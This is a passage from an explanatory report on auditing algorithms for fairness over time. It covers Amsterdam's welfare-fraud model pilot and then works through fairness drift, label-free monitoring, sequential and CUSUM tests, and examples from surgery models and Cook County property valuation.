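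In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Reweighting alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. When the city tested the reweighted model on earlier applications, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, but by the end of the pilot that gap had reversed too.

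The applicants may have changed, but a general fall in base rates would not be enough to explain the result. Suppose the reweighted model had equal false positive shares of 13.7% at the base rates in the table, and therefore false positive rates of 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If the base rate were 10% in both groups during the pilot, the shares would be about 31% and 23%, which is worse for non-Dutch applicants. To reverse the gap, either the base rates would have to change very differently in the two groups, or applicants with nothing to investigate would have to differ from earlier ones in the features the model uses.

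Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for ordinary applications because the training data contained so many positive cases. That would explain why the model flagged too many people. It would explain the reversal only if the order of the groups depended on the threshold, for example because many Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate scored just above 0.56.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. The reported difference of 22% would fit a model that wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. In that case z would be 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The reported difference would also fit rates of 20% and 24.4%, but z would then be 2.1, which is statistically significant.

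The staff who judged the flagged applications could also have caused the change. Their decisions affected real applicants in the pilot but not in the first test. If the staff became more reluctant to confirm flags for some groups, the model would seem to make more mistakes about those groups.

Lighthouse Reports has published the counts of right and wrong decisions by group, before and after reweighting, so anyone can check whether the gaps in the pilot were larger than chance would often produce. The counts can't show what caused the gaps. Testing the threshold would require each applicant's score, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. But the city ran other tests for the journalists and sent them the totals, so it could do the same for this one.

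According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center, however, says a person was to review the same applications. The city could have learned more by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model. Both would then have screened similar applicants during the same months, and a gap that appeared only in the model's half would have suggested that the model caused it.

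### What can change after release

Fairness drift occurs when a product's performance changes over time by different amounts for different groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". A product that gets worse by the same amount for everyone has performance drift but not fairness drift.

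Drift has many causes. A recession can make one group of borrowers more likely to default. Applicants may start using language models to write their résumés, so employers can infer less about them from good writing. A vendor may update the software, or recruiters may gradually stop reading its lower-ranked suggestions.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens if only the base rates change. They assume that the classifier's inputs keep the same distribution among qualified people in each group, and among unqualified people in each group. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a classifier that met equalized odds still does, but selection rates and precision change. If group B's base rate in the hiring example rose from 30% to 40%, the screen would start to pass the four-fifths rule without any change to the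 software.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier cannot keep meeting demographic parity when base rates change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. Amsterdam's false positive share also depends on base rates, so it is a poor criterion to carry over from a set of suspicious cases to ordinary applications.

### Monitoring before the labels arrive

Labels can take a long time to arrive. An employer may need a year to learn whether someone it hired does the job well, and a lender may wait longer to see whether a loan is repaid. Until then, a reviewer can track each group's selection rate, average score and share of missing inputs, as well as how often staff overrule the product. The reviewer can also repeat paired-input tests, which don't need labels either, whenever the vendor updates the software.

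Selection rates can also give an estimate of the base rate, if the error rates have stayed the same:

base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the hiring screen's selection rate for group B rises from 38% to 44%. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the estimated base rate is (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 40%. But the same rise would occur if the base rate were still 30% and the false positive rate had increased to 29%. The reviewer can't tell from the selection rate alone whether the applicants got better or the screen got worse, and so still needs labels for at least a random sample.

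In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) measured this kind of change at Barcelona's public employment service, where staff search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the service had no record of retraining the system or trying to narrow the gap. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%.

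Halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so falling rates explain just part of the change. If there were about as many women as men each year, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The data do not include candidates' skills or experience, so they cannot show whether equally qualified women were doing better. About a quarter of the records also lacked the candidate's gender.

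### Why repeated tests raise more false alarms

Testing a product every month makes a false alarm more likely, just as comparing many groups does. If each monthly test uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair product has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Combining the new data with the old reduces this problem but does not solve it. If the reviewer tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. This is because the measured gap fluctuates as data arrive, and the reviewer stops when it happens to be large. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm would eventually be almost certain.

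Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive gradually. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and a maximum number of cases.
2. After each new case, find the pair of selection rates that best fits the data and breaks the tolerance, and the pair that best fits the data and respects it.
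3. Calculate how probable the data would be under each pair, divide the first probability by the second, and take the natural logarithm of the result.
4. If this number reaches 2.77, stop and report a violation. If it falls to −1.56, stop and report that the product complies. Otherwise, continue with the next case.
5. If the cases run out first, report that the test is inconclusive.

The limits come from the error rates the reviewer wants. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a violation, they are

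upper limit = log(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77

lower limit = log(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56

Suppose the hiring screen keeps selecting 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The pair of selection rates that best fits the data is then 50% and 38%, which exceeds the tolerance. The best-fitting pair within the tolerance is about 46.5% and 41.5%. After 100 people from each group, the test statistic is only 0.5, so the test continues. It reaches 2.77 after about 555 people per group, and the screen fails. If both selection rates were 44%, the test would report compliance after about 615 people per group.

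Because the test checks the data repeatedly, it reports a violation only when the measured gap exceeds the tolerance by about 2.35 standard errors, rather than the 1.64 required for a test carried out only once. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not guarantee a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, because the limits come from a simpler test that compares two fixed possibilities. A reviewer can check the actual rate by running the test many times on simulated data with a gap exactly at the tolerance, and raise the upper limit if the rate is too high.

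The test saves more data when the gap is further from the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested it on models that predict income, with a tolerance of five points and a limit of 4,000 cases. When the gap in selection rates was 17 points, it found the violation in every run, after about 200 cases on average. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,350 cases and was inconclusive in a quarter of runs for one model. For a gap of 7.5 points in true positive rates, it was inconclusive in 80% of runs.

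This test assumes that the gap stays the same while the data arrive. Reviewers can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect a gap that appears later. Each month they add the gap minus a set limit to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. With a limit of five points, monthly gaps of 4, 6, 9, 8 and 9 produce totals of 0, 1, 5, 8 and 12. An alarm set at 10 would sound in the fifth month.

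A CUSUM can miss a brief or moderate rise in the gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested one on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with a limit of 10 points. In one case, a simulated shift raised the gap from 1 point to nearly 13, but the gap did not stay above the limit long enough to trigger an alarm.

### Fairness drift in medicine and property tax

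The longest record of fairness drift comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on almost 1.6 million operations. These were research models run on past records, so their predictions did not affect anyone's care.

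The gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three models. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Its calibration gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions became less reliable for men, so a hospital that monitored only that gap would have seen an improvement.

Davis and colleagues also corrected the models whenever calibration worsened for patients as a whole. This brought the readmission model's accuracy gap between men and women back to about its original size but did not narrow the pneumonia model's. Women had only about 9% of the operations, so a correction based on all patients mostly reflected how the model performed for men. The pneumonia model's racial gap also remained, although accuracy improved for both Black and white patients.

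Each update to a model needs its own fairness test. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine tests that run the old and new models on the same people, so that a change in the population cannot be mistaken for an effect of the update. In some of their simulations, nominal 95% intervals often did not contain the true size of the change, even when they showed its direction correctly. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's results as well as the gap between groups, since the gap can narrow because one group's results have worsened.

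Liu (2026) found in *Fairness Drift* that fairness can change even while a product's outputs stay fixed. Cook County, Illinois, uses a model to value homes for property tax and updates each area's values every three years. In 2017, before the county introduced its current model, a home in the southern suburbs that sold for twice as much as another had a taxable value about 27% lower relative to its price, so owners of cheaper homes paid too much. Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and this gap narrowed to about 23% while the 2017 values were still in force.

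When the new model was first used in these suburbs in 2023, it made no detectable difference to this unfairness. Prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, the same system had removed about half of the unfairness in 2021. A reviewer who studied only one of these areas could have misjudged the model's overall effect.

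Liu argues that audits should happen when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring tools. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification and makes providers collect performance data, but does not specify what result should prompt a review. Colorado's 2024 law would have required yearly assessments, but its replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that requirement.

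A reviewer can combine the two approaches by scheduling regular full tests and listing the events that would bring the next one forward, such as a software update, a new threshold or a large change in one group's selection rate. The schedule should allow enough time to collect the data. With a tolerance of five points, testing the hiring screen requires about 1,350 qualified applicants per group, so an employer with 100 a month from group B would need more than a year. The plan should also name the person who can suspend the product and the process that would replace it, since going back to human decisions may bring back an uncorrected bias.
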